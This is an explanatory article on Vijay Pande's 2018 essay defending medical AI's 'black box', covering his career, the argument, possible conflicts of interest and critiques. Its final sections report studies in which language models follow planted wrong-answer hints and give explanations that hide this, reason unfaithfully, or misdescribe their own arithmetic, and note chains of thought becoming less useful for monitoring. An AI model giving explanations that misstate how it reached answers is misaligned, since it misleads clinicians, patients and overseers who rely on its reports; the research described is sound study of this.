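# Vijay Pande's argument that AI's "black box" is nothing to fear

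## Vijay Pande's work and the meaning of "black box"

Vijay Pande is a biophysicist and venture capitalist. He started Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, and later founded the biology and health fund at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In January 2018 he published "Artificial Intelligence's 'Black Box' Is Nothing to Fear", an opinion essay in The New York Times about using AI systems in medicine when nobody can fully explain how they work. People who argue about such systems use "black box" loosely and often confuse it with separate questions about explanation.

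### Black boxes, interpretability and explanations

Suppose a clinic wants software to estimate whether a patient's sore throat comes from a virus or from bacteria, the only one of the two that antibiotics can treat. It could use a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic. Training on past cases, rather than a programmer, determines the network's numerical settings. The clinic enters a photograph of the throat and the patient's temperature, and the network outputs "82% bacterial".

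This network is a **black box**, meaning people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings. That can be true even when nobody is hiding anything. An engineer could print out every setting in the network, perhaps millions of numbers, and still not know why this patient got 82% and the last one got 40%.

**Interpretability** is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from input to output. The throat network has little of it. A points score would have much more. It could give one point each for fever, swollen neck glands, white patches on the tonsils and the absence of a cough, with a swab test for anyone who reaches three. The score is an **inherently interpretable model**, meaning that its form is simple enough for people to read its calculation as the reason for its output. A doctor can see which points a patient got and object to one of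 them, for example because the patient's glands have been swollen for months for another reason.

If the clinic prefers the network, it can still ask for a **post hoc explanation**, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common kind is a heat map that highlights the parts of the photograph where small changes would most affect the result. If the map highlights the tonsils, that is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show why they affect the result. The network might be responding to white patches or to glare from the camera flash, and the map could look the same either way. A post hoc explanation may not match what the model did. The points score doesn't have this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

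The choice is hard for a clinic when the network is right more often than the points score. Pande's essay contributed to that dispute, and he already had experience with both transparent and opaque methods when he wrote it.

### From protein physics to venture capital

Pande trained as a physicist. According to *Vijay Pande*, his Stanford University faculty profile, he earned his first degree at Princeton in 1992 and a doctorate at MIT in 1995, with a thesis on statistical models of protein folding. After a fellowship at Berkeley, he moved to Stanford, where he became a professor of chemistry, held appointments in structural biology and computer science, and directed the biophysics program.

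Pande's group launched Folding@home in October 2000 to get around a shortage of computing power. A cell builds each protein as a string of amino acids, which then folds into the three-dimensional shape it needs to function. Pande, Bowman and Richardson (2020), in *World’s Largest Supercomputer v. Biology’s Toughest Problems*, described the program as simulating how atoms push and pull on each other. The computer works out the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and starts again. Each step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take thousandths of a second to fold, so simulating a single folding event can take about a trillion steps.

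Volunteers can't divide those steps among themselves, because each step begins from the result of the one before. The project therefore runs many short simulations from different starting shapes. A server sends one piece to each volunteer's computer, which works on it with spare capacity and returns the result. The researchers then sort the shapes into a limited number of states and count how often the protein passes from one state to another. Say an unfolded protein folds in one out of every thousand runs of 50 nanoseconds. The average folding time is then about 50 microseconds, although no single computer has simulated anything that long. The states and the probabilities of moving between them make up a Markov state model. In 2010 the group used one to follow a small protein called NTL9 over 1.5 milliseconds, using individual runs about a hundred times shorter.

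During the COVID-19 pandemic, the volunteers' machines together reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 billion billion calculations a second. Greg Bowman, a former student of Pande's, now leads the project.

A simulation like this is large, but it is not a black box. Physicists chose the rules for the forces, and a researcher can work out what pushed any atom at any step. The output is hard to interpret because there is so much of it. A neural network presents a different problem because its rules come from the training data and nobody wrote them down.

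Pande joined a16z in 2014 as a professor in residence, according to *A Personal Update*, his statement announcing his departure. In November 2015 he became a general partner and took charge of the firm's first biology fund, worth $200 million. According to Primack (2015), in *Software is now eating medicine*, the firm raised new money for the fund from its existing investors, and Pande named three areas of interest: machine learning in medicine, software that delivers behavioral therapy, and laboratory experiments that customers can order through the cloud. In *When Software Eats Bio*, an interview with his own firm, Pande (2015) explained that the fund would back software companies working in biology and avoid traditional biotech. His reason was that computing had become cheap, while drugs had been getting more expensive to develop for four decades. For $400 a day, anyone in 2015 could rent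 as much computing power from Amazon as Folding@home had once used to set a world record.

The business grew quickly. A second fund raised $450 million, according to Xconomy's *Five Questions With a16z’s Vijay Pande on AI and Making New Drugs*. In January 2025 the firm announced a further fund of up to $500 million with the drug maker Eli Lilly, according to a16z's *Andreessen Horowitz Partners with Lilly to Launch First-of-Its-Kind Biotech Ecosystem Fund* (2025). a16z's Bio + Health practice is reported to have had about $3 billion under management, though some accounts give about $4 billion. It is unclear what the extra $1 billion consists of, and the Lilly fund would cover at most half of it.

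Pande stepped down as head of the practice in December 2024 and moved to an AI role at the firm. He left in 2025 and founded VZVC, a venture firm for AI-driven healthcare, with the startup investor Zack Werner. Stanford now lists him as an adjunct professor.

### Machine learning for drug discovery

Besides running simulations, Pande's lab trained models to predict how a molecule will behave, such as whether it will dissolve in water, stick to a target protein or poison a patient. These predictions can reduce the number of compounds a drug developer has to make and test. Much of this work went into DeepChem, an open-source software library, and MoleculeNet, a collection of datasets on which researchers can compare their methods. Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues (2017) complained in *MoleculeNet* that most new algorithms had until then been tested on different data, so nobody could tell whether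 a new method was an improvement.

The collection began with 17 datasets covering more than 700,000 compounds. Some hold quantum-mechanical properties of single molecules, and others hold effects on the human body, such as the recorded side effects of 1,427 approved drugs. They vary enormously in size. The largest has about 438,000 compounds and the smallest 642, because chemical measurements take special instruments and expert supervision. (Labeling photographs for image recognition is much cheaper.)

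A molecule has to become a list of numbers before a model can use it. Most of the datasets store each molecule as a line of text that describes its atoms and bonds; ethanol, for example, is CCO. Most conventional algorithms need an input of fixed length, but molecules vary in size. The molecular fingerprint is an established solution. The software gives each atom other than hydrogen an identifier, then works outward from it along the bonds to identify larger and larger fragments. It converts all the fragments into a fixed-length string of ones and zeros. The rules are the same for every task.

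A graph convolutional network, a type of neural network for data made of linked points, replaces those fixed rules with adjustable ones. Each atom starts with a short list of numbers describing properties such as its element and connections. The network updates each atom's list by combining it with its neighbors' lists, repeats this several times, and adds up the results to get one list for the whole molecule. Training adjusts how the lists are combined so that the final list, called a learned representation, is useful for the task. A learned representation is harder to interpret than a fingerprint because its numbers have no assigned meaning, whereas a chemist can usually trace a one in a fingerprint back to a fragment.

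Wu and colleagues trained models on 80% of each dataset, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. For several datasets, they put molecules with different structural frameworks into different portions, so that a model could not do well just by recognizing molecules similar to those in its training data. For a set of protein-binding measurements that goes back to 1982, they trained on older data and tested on newer data, as happens in real drug development.

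Learned representations broadly performed best, but Wu and colleagues noted some caveats. The table illustrates one of them with four sample comparisons between a graph network and logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted input features. The ROC score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive compound above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The PRC score reflects how many of the compounds a model picks out are real positives.

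| Task | Positives / negatives | ROC, logistic regression | ROC, graph network | PRC, logistic regression | PRC, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | 128 / 21 | 0.691 | 0.791 | 0.932 | 0.959 |
| Liver and bile side effects | 64 / 79 | 0.659 | 0.675 | 0.612 | 0.620 |
| Estrogen receptor activity | 81 / 553 | 0.612 | 0.705 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| HIV inhibition | 132 / 4,059 | 0.724 | 0.783 | 0.236 | 0.169 |

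The graph network does better everywhere except in the last column of the last row. Only about 3% of the compounds in the HIV test inhibit the virus, and there the simpler method was better at ranking real inhibitors at the top of its list. This matters because a lab can test only the top of the list. These are single examples and the smaller gaps may mean little, but they fit the general finding that learned representations do poorly when positives are rare, or when a complex task comes with little data.

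On the quantum-mechanical and biophysical datasets, using an input that encodes physics could matter more than the choice of algorithm. One such input is the Coulomb matrix, a table that gives, for every pair of atoms in the molecule, the product of their nuclear charges divided by the distance between them. A model that starts from this table doesn't have to learn from data that nuclei repel each other.

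MoleculeNet is still widely used. *Impact of Domain Knowledge and Multi-Modality on Intelligent Molecular Property Prediction* (2024), a survey of the field, uses it as the main benchmark because it is broad and popular. Its popularity doesn't show how well its scores predict success in real drug discovery.

The technology behind Genesis, an AI drug-discovery company, came from Pande's Stanford group, according to Xconomy. The company's founder, Evan Feinberg, co-authored MoleculeNet with Pande.

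### Looking inside the lab's own network

Two months before the New York Times essay, Pande's group published a paper about a hard-to-understand neural network it had built and a way to understand it better. In *Variational Encoding of Complex Dynamics*, Hernández, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2017) wanted to compress protein simulations, which can track thousands of quantities at once, into a single number that follows the slowest and most important change. Pande supervised the work. He was already a partner at a16z, and the paper's disclosures also list his seats on the boards of several companies, including the health companies Freenome and Omada Health.

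The group's established tool for this job, tICA, takes the distances between parts of the protein and finds the weighted sum of them that changes most slowly. It is interpretable because the weights show which distances matter, but a weighted sum can only capture simple relationships. The new network, which the group called a variational dynamics encoder, compresses the distances through several layers into one number, then uses that number to predict the distances a short time later. Hernández and colleagues saw a frequent trade-off between the ability to model complex behavior and interpretability. They used "interpretability" fairly narrowly, to mean how easily a scientist can tell which inputs matter.

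They tried the network on villin, a fragment of 35 amino acids that folds quickly and sometimes misfolds. The network separated the folded, unfolded and misfolded shapes with a single number, while tICA needed two. A Markov state model built on the network's output had a slowest timescale of about 1,620 nanoseconds, compared with 770 for the best tICA version. A longer timescale is better because, given enough data, a model of this kind can underestimate the slowest timescale but not overestimate it.

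To find out which distances the network relied on, the group adapted saliency maps, a method from image recognition much like the heat map of the sore throat. They gave the network a misfolded shape and measured how far its prediction was from the folded shape. Then they worked backwards through the network to calculate how much that error would change with a small change in each input distance. The score for an input *x* is the derivative ∂L/∂*x*, where L is the error. They repeated this over 200 transitions from misfolded to folded and took the median score for each distance.

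The five highest scores were all for distances involving the amino acids around position 19, an asparagine near the middle of the chain. In the misfolded shape, this asparagine sits too close to the first helix. Hernández and colleagues suggested that replacing it with proline or glycine might prevent this misfolding. They wrote that the method let them "peer into the 'black box'" of the network.

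Their post hoc explanation was useful because it produced a specific prediction that a biochemist could test in the lab. They did not run that experiment, so the paper does not show whether the asparagine matters to the real protein or only to the network. The group noted that the method works only if a researcher already knows enough about the protein to choose the starting and ending shapes. They also did not recommend the network as a full replacement for tICA, partly because its training depended on how they divided the data. A small batch of simulation data may contain only one instance of the slow process that the network is supposed to capture, whereas tICA uses the whole dataset at once.

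## What the 2018 essay argues and what Pande has said since

Pande's essay, published in The New York Times on January 25, 2018, replied to two warnings. MIT Technology Review had cautioned in a 2017 article, "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", that even experts cannot really tell how the most advanced algorithms work. The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University that studies AI's effects on society, had advised public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education not to use such technology.

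Pande answered by defending AI in medicine but did not return to courts, welfare offices or schools. His comparison with doctors doesn't easily apply to all of those settings. A judge, for example, often has to give written reasons that a higher court can review.

In July 2020 a16z republished the essay on its website as *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare* (2020). The quotations below come from that version, which differs slightly in wording from the original. In a passage about divorce, for instance, a16z has "those inside of it" instead of the Times's "those in the relationship". The firm also released a recording of Pande reading the essay, with notes that extend the title to AI "in Healthcare and Everywhere".

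Two casebooks include Pande's *Artificial Intelligence’s ‘Black Box’ Is Nothing to Fear* (2018). One is for a fall 2020 course on the ethics and governance of AI. The other is called *Governing Digital Technology*, and the essay takes up two of its pages. Both are on H2O, an open casebook platform that Harvard Law School's library runs. Teachers at other schools also publish there, so the listings alone don't establish that a Harvard class read the essay.

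### The argument step by step

Pande did not number his premises, but his reasoning comes down to this:

1. Doctors cannot fully explain how they reach a diagnosis.
2. AI is no less transparent than a doctor, and people can interrogate it in ways they cannot interrogate a brain.
3. People already rely on human judgment that nobody can fully explain, often with good results.
4. (Unstated) People should hold AI to the same standard of explanation as they hold doctors.
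5. Therefore, the fear of AI's black box is misplaced.

To support the first premise, Pande imagines a patient asking a doctor how she made a diagnosis. The doctor could mention some of the data she used but could not list every study, mentor and past case that shaped her judgment. She might also have followed a hunch or responded to something she never consciously noticed. Pande concludes that human intelligence has always been a black box.

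An AI system making the same diagnosis could draw on everything known about the patient, plus anonymous data from countless others. Pande contrasts this with a doctor's intuition, which comes from a fairly small number of local patients. This claim about evidence is separate from the claim about transparency, because more data may make a diagnosis more accurate without making it easier to understand. The sore-throat network could train on a million cases and still output "82% bacterial" without giving a reason.

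Pande supports the third premise with everyday cases, and gives the most space to divorce. A couple may say they split up because of infidelity, but another couple in a similar situation stays together, and even the people involved can't fully explain the difference. Like a post hoc explanation, the stated reason may be true and still leave out most of what happened. The example is less helpful for judging whether to trust an unexplained decision. A patient has to decide whether to act on a diagnosis, while outsiders rarely need to check a couple's reasons for divorcing.

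Pande also uses weather forecasts as an example, which is a strange choice. In 2018 forecasters relied mostly on simulations built from known physics, much like Folding@home's, and they could compare each forecast with the actual weather a day later. People had good reasons to trust the forecasts that had little to do with accepting a black box.

The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise. Someone could agree that doctors are black boxes and conclude that both doctors and AI should give better explanations. Someone else could ask more of AI because hospitals everywhere might install the same faulty model. Under Pande's argument, this second demand is a double standard, because it asks AI for explanations that people don't ask of humans in the same job. He doesn't argue that the two standards should match. In *Fear the Black Box*, a direct reply to the essay, Berjon identified two further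 assumptions: that AI is opaque in the same way as a person, and that only opacity matters for trust.

Pande expects a new kind of professional who manages "a team of AI workers" instead of making each decision, much as airline pilots use autopilots to land in bad weather. He predicts that doctors will no longer "drive" the primary diagnosis, but will make sure it is relevant to the patient and decide when to offer more clarification or a "narrative explanation". It's unclear where that explanation would come from if the doctor did not make the diagnosis and cannot see how the AI did. The autopilot comparison doesn't settle this, because engineers wrote the rules an autopilot follows.

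Pande ends with a concession: "None of this dismisses or ignores the need for AI oversight." He does not say who should oversee AI or what they should check.

### Both a black box and "more transparent"

Pande accepts that AI is a black box and also calls it "the more transparent of intelligences". He most plausibly means that AI is easier to examine than a human brain, since he cannot mean that people understand how it works. An engineer can look up every number in a neural network, run the network again on the same patient, change one input and see how the output changes. Nobody can do this with a doctor's brain.

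But Pande doesn't keep to this sense. Near the end he calls the black box "more of a feature, not a bug", arguing that it is easier to "capture and explain" what happens inside AI than inside a mind. Access is enough to capture what happens, but explaining it takes understanding, which the critics thought was missing.

He also predicts that "we'll basically need AI to understand AI". If so, people would have to rely on one system's account of another and would need some way to tell whether that account was right. At a16z's annual summit in November 2017, Pande had already given a talk about computers coming to understand biology more deeply than people ever could. He argued there that many parts of biology have become too big and messy for people to comprehend, as Bigelow reported in *A16Z Bio Fund’s Pande Sees A.I. as Way to Ride Bio Innovation* (2018). That is a good reason to use machine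 learning, but it also makes the transparency claim harder to defend, because a correct diagnosis might then rest on patterns that no person could follow, however good the tools.

Pande also wrote in the present tense that AI is more transparent than the human mind, but some of his support for this was prediction. He lists four things that could help people interpret AI. Two of them, auditing models and finding gaps in what they have learned, were possible to some extent in 2018. The others were debugging tools "that will inevitably be built" and brain-computer interfaces, which might one day augment human intelligence. These predictions could support a claim that AI will become more transparent than the human mind, but they aren't evidence that it already was.

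Pande didn't mention better evidence from his own lab. Its saliency maps would have supported the more modest claim that researchers can sometimes get a useful clue from an opaque network when they already know a lot about the problem.

Pande also wrote that people "can — and should" interrogate AI. He is therefore closer to his critics than the title suggests, because he treats opacity as something that needs work. They mostly disagree about what to do in the meantime. AI Now wanted public agencies to hold off on using black-box AI, while Pande wanted people to stop worrying about the black box and concentrate on the opportunity.

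### Overlap with a16z's investments

The essay opens with four medical uses of AI: classifying skin lesions, detecting very early cancer from blood samples, predicting heart disease, and identifying compounds that could extend healthy life. The last three resemble the work of companies that a16z has funded.

Freenome is developing a blood test for cancer. a16z led its seed round and then its $65 million Series A, and Pande joined the board in March 2017, ten months before the essay. When it announced the Series A, a16z (2017) wrote that machine learning could handle biology's complexity "without oversimplification, overfitting, or bias". Cardiogram, whose funding a16z (2016) announced in October 2016, looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in Apple Watch data. BioAge, another investment Pande led, searches for drugs that act on the biology of aging.

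Pande named none of these companies in the essay. The a16z version carries only the firm's general disclaimer, which covers matters such as investment advice and the use of some information from companies in its funds. Readers would have to match the examples to the investments on their own. By contrast, his lab's 2017 paper on protein simulations disclosed his seat on Freenome's board.

The connection was easier to see in Bigelow's interview, published twelve days after the essay. Pande offered Freenome and Cardiogram as examples of AI in health care, and Bigelow identified both as a16z investments. Pande told Xconomy that Cardiogram could reach "that high level of predictability, at 97 percent", without explaining what the figure measured. The measure matters because most people don't have atrial fibrillation. If 3% of wearers had it, a program that always answered "no" would also be right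 97% of the time.

None of this shows why Pande chose his examples. They were prominent uses of medical AI in 2018, and an investor who believed in the approach would naturally put money into it. Still, he had a financial interest in hospitals and regulators accepting such systems, and readers of the essay could reasonably want to know that.

### Pande's views before and after 2018

Pande does not seem to have withdrawn the 2018 claim, and a16z republished the essay with its argument unchanged. In his later writing and interviews, he still concludes that people should not fear medical AI, but he relies less on the idea that AI is more transparent than a human mind. His view of what doctors will do has changed more.

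In the 2015 interview about a16z's first biology fund, Pande compared medical AI to a spellchecker. Software would go through thousands of images and flag the important ones for a radiologist, who would make the final judgment. A writer can dismiss a flagged word at a glance if it's someone's name. But in the same interview, Pande hoped for algorithms that would go beyond radiologists and predict biopsy results without a biopsy. A radiologist could not easily overrule such a program, because it would be responding to things the radiologist can't see. The 2018 essay, in which doctors no longer drive the diagnosis, follows more naturally from this hope than from the spellchecker comparison.

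Pande returned to public fears about AI after the release of ChatGPT. In *To Make a Difference in Health Care*, published in Time, he argued that medicine would need specialist AI (Pande, 2023). He saw the arrival of products such as ChatGPT less as a technical breakthrough than as the moment when the public noticed AI.

A month later, Pande (2023) made a broader case in Fortune with *A.I. fear-mongering won’t make the world a better place*. He dismissed the idea that AI would escape human control, at least with any technology people could build in the foreseeable future. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but opposed heavy regulation in the United States, and expected any necessary rules to come later, as they did for cars. The car comparison is not entirely reassuring, since by his own account cars had transformed travel before anyone thought of seat belts.

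Pande does not discuss black boxes in the Fortune article. The closest he comes to the 2018 comparison is a remark that human knowledge has always been imperfect. He reports that the use of AI in American radiology departments rose from zero in 2015 to 30% in 2020, and says it speeds up initial diagnoses, which a doctor can then double-check. AI in this role is closer to the spellchecker than to workers managed by a doctor. The bylines in Fortune and Time both give his position at a16z and his focus on biopharma and health care.

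Pande came closest to qualifying the essay in a February 2024 interview with Software Engineering Daily, a podcast for programmers. He said AI could already act as a "co-pilot" for doctors and perhaps take over some nursing work. But he also asked who would assess the AI and make sure it worked as intended, and he proposed a new medical specialty for doctors who also understand AI, much as radiology grew up around imaging. This adds some of the detail missing from his 2018 concession about oversight. The specialists would apparently check how well AI performs, but he didn't claim they could explain each diagnosis.

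In the same interview Pande described people training models on patients' medical records with the last ten years removed, then testing whether the models could predict those years. Such a test can show that a model's predictions are accurate, but not how it makes them. He expected that within 10 to 20 years it would seem crazy to ask a human to do what doctors do now, and pointed to chess and stock trading, where computers had overtaken experts. Results in both of those fields are easy to measure, whereas a doctor may never find out whether a diagnosis was correct, particularly if the patient gets better anyway or goes elsewhere.

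Over these years Pande has also argued that biology is turning from a science of discovery into a kind of engineering. In the Scientific American article *How to Engineer Biology*, he contrasted expensive bridges, which rarely fail, with expensive drugs, which often do. The comparison fits awkwardly with a defense of black boxes, since bridges are reliable partly because engineers understand the forces on them. But Pande seems to use the word "engineering" more loosely. He told Xconomy that traditional discovery was "more like winning the lottery", whereas engineers can plan ahead and make steady improvements. A team can also improve a black box this way, as long as it can measure the results.

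AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example from Pande's own field. Unlike Folding@home, it uses a neural network and predicts the final shape directly. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in laboratories, even if they don't know how the network arrived at them. In the a16z podcast *Why Computer Science Subsumed Biotech*, Pande and Harris (2024) discussed why AlphaFold had advanced so quickly. Pande gave much of the credit to a team of professional programmers and engineers, whereas academic labs had relied on perhaps 20 or 30 people, many of them graduate students.

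Pande was still making the case for biology as engineering in August 2026, when he spoke to TechCrunch about his new firm. According to the summary in Nana Bianca's *We're not doing 30 bets a year*, he also complained that clinical trials remain extremely expensive and argued that AI will transform medicine only if researchers have open, shared datasets. His emphasis had changed since 2024, when he told Software Engineering Daily that good data helps protect a company from competitors and that he preferred startups to generate their own from the first day. Open data would also give outsiders a better chance of finding shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

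## Is an AI system more opaque than a doctor?

In a direct reply to Pande's essay, Berjon argued that its comparison of AI with doctors is wrong about doctors. A doctor's colleagues expect her to retrace her reasoning in steps that another person could reproduce. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, they can point to the step where she made the mistake. Nobody expects her to list the neurons that fired while she was thinking, and the list would be gibberish anyway. Berjon concluded that medical reasoning is not a black box at all, whereas much of machine learning offers little more than the software version of that list.

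Programmers wrote the rules of many older AI systems by hand, often after experts had recorded their own reasoning, so people could look up which rules led to a conclusion. A trained neural network has no such rules to look up.

Berjon and Pande are partly talking about different things. Pande is right that a doctor can't describe everything that led her to a diagnosis, but as Berjon points out, she can usually give reasons that support it. A colleague who wants to check the diagnosis mostly needs those reasons.

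### Questioning a surprising diagnosis

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on medical exam questions. One question describes a six-month-old boy with light skin and silver hair who keeps getting bacterial infections. Under the microscope, some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. Suppose a doctor diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that affects both immune cells and pigment.

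A colleague who expected a more common immune deficiency can ask the doctor why she diagnosed this one. She might answer that the common ones would explain the boy's infections but not his hair, and that his white cells seem to swallow microbes without killing them. The colleague can check the diagnosis by looking at the same slide and ordering a genetic test. Her answer is useful even if it doesn't describe how she reached the diagnosis. She may have recognized the disease at once because she had seen a baby with the same hair before, and worked out the other reasons afterwards. The evidence would support the diagnosis just as well, but her answer would be a poor guide to how she'd diagnose the next baby, who might have the disease but darker hair.

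Now suppose the diagnosis comes from a neural network that takes photographs and blood slides as input. Nobody can get reasons from it in words, and a heat map could at most highlight the hair and the white cells. Berjon wrote that it can be difficult to tell whether a surprising output is "a flash of genius or a bug". An engineer could darken the hair in the photograph and run the network again, a test nobody can run on a doctor. If the output changes, the engineer learns that the network depends on hair color, but not whether that dependence makes sense.

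People can do both with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can change the question and run it again, or ask for reasons and get them in fluent medical English. A colleague can check those reasons against the slide, as with the doctor's, and if they hold up, they support the diagnosis whether or not the model used them to reach it. The boy's parents, asking a chatbot at home, can't check the slide, so the stated reasons are informative to them only if they are related to how the model reached its answer.

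### How well people know their own reasons

Psychology offers stronger support for Pande's view of doctors than his example about divorce does. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain themselves often name a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

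The stocking study doesn't show that doctors' explanations are usually false. Shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to report, while a doctor treating a sick child usually has several. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also defended some kinds of self-report, especially those given while a person is still working on a problem. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, saw their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarized views on introspection. If Ericsson and Simon are right, what a doctor says while thinking aloud at the bedside is more reliable than the same doctor's defense of the decision a month later.

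Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) described for the British Psychological Society, think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. A patient may find a doctor's decision clear only because the explanation sounds familiar.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used this kind of evidence to argue much as Pande does. They worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduced their case to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision maker, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that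 it should be more transparent.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) notes that doctors who decide whether to admit a patient to intensive care often rely partly on intuition, which can include biases they aren't aware of. Hospitals don't usually demand a full account of that intuition. Doctors also prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. The same review raises objections to opaque models too, including the question of how a doctor can take responsibility for a decision based on a model she doesn't understand.

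Hill rejects the double-standard argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Even if AI systems and doctors are equally opaque, different standards may be justified, because a hospital can choose a model that is easier to interpret and has no similar choice with doctors' brains. Asking for that model isn't obviously unfair, unless it would be worse for patients.

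However, an explanation could do more harm than no explanation if it makes a doctor less careful. Abgrall and colleagues reported that clinicians may trust models too much when they come with explanations, and seem to become worse at catching the models' major errors.

### Conversation and responsibility

In *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, Fenech and Buston (2020) accepted that the brain is a black box but pointed out that people can talk with a human decision maker. The silver-haired boy's parents don't need a complete account of the doctor's thinking, but they might want to know why the hair matters or whether their next child could have the disease. Fenech and Buston therefore suggested that regulators might ask for deeper explanations where a tool is riskier or its patients are more vulnerable, instead of requiring full explanations everywhere.

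A doctor is also accountable for her explanation. If she says she ruled out another disease with a blood test, colleagues can look for the result and hold her responsible if there isn't one. Responsibility for an AI tool has to fall on the people around it. Fenech and Buston thought it reasonable for the clinician to be liable while the tool only assists, with more liability moving to the manufacturer as the tool becomes more autonomous. But a patient might struggle to prove that an algorithm caused an injury if nobody can explain its decision. One legal remedy would be to presume the manufacturer at fault unless it can show otherwise, as courts have done with injuries from machinery. The patient could then win compensation without an explanation of the algorithm's decision.

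Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, think AI could also take part in the conversation. In an article for Warwick Business School, they accept that people often invent reasons for their actions without meaning to mislead, but human explanations are still useful because other people test them. Chater and Myers want users to test AI in the same way, by asking what would change the answer, comparing responses to related questions and pointing out contradictions. Someone could ask a chatbot whether it would still diagnose Chediak-Higashi if the boy's parents both had silver hair, then later reword the question about the parents' hair to see whether the answers are consistent.

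This is the most promising version of Pande's claim that people can interrogate AI, because it doesn't require anyone to understand a network's internal arithmetic. Chater and Myers admit that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable. They also note that people have similar minds and bodies, which makes it safer to infer something about a person's reasoning from what they say. With a language model, researchers have to test whether that inference works.

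### Comparing a model's reasons with its behavior

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a **chain of thought**, before their final answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an account faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it omits some calculations.

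They describe an experiment like the one with the stockings, in which researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Newer models seem to have largely overcome this weakness. When Afolabi and colleagues tried something similar with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the position made very little difference to their answers.

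A blunter test still misled ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Afolabi and colleagues took 100 medical exam questions and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so about half the time. Following the hint is forgivable, since a medical student might also trust an examiner who gave away the answer. But most of these explanations would lead a reader to think the medical evidence had determined the answer. The result is also a problem for Chater and Myers, because a skeptical question can contain a hint. If a doctor asks, "Isn't this just a common immune deficiency?", the model might change its answer without any new evidence.

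Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they took as a sign that many of the stated reasons had little effect on it. This evidence is weaker, because a good doctor might not change her answer after such a deletion either. If the question left out the boy's silver hair, for example, his light skin and blood slide would still point to the same disease.

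*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. The researchers changed clinically meaningful details in questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a disease. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". The model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

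Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually fine. It is more worrying that the reasoning didn't reflect the change, but even that can be harmless if the patient's age is irrelevant to the question. The models were also fairly small, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to the best current systems.

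Exam questions may make a model's stated reasoning look worse than it is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reviews earlier findings that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when a model can't perform well without it. If a model can answer immediately, the steps it writes may play no part in reaching the answer. This might help explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test on 150 medical licensing questions, found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Explanations could be more faithful in difficult cases that force a model to work through several steps.

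More capable models may need to write out their reasoning less often, though. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Medical researchers shouldn't assume that chains of thought will explain models better as the models improve. Barez and colleagues looked at 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and found that 14 relied on them as a true account of the model's reasoning.

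### Access to the numbers and understanding them

Researchers can sometimes catch a model's false explanation by examining its internal activity. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. In fact, one part of the network estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts did more exact addition. Researchers could trace this calculation directly, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only infer hidden causes from how people behaved. This is good evidence for Pande's claim that AI is easier to examine than a brain.

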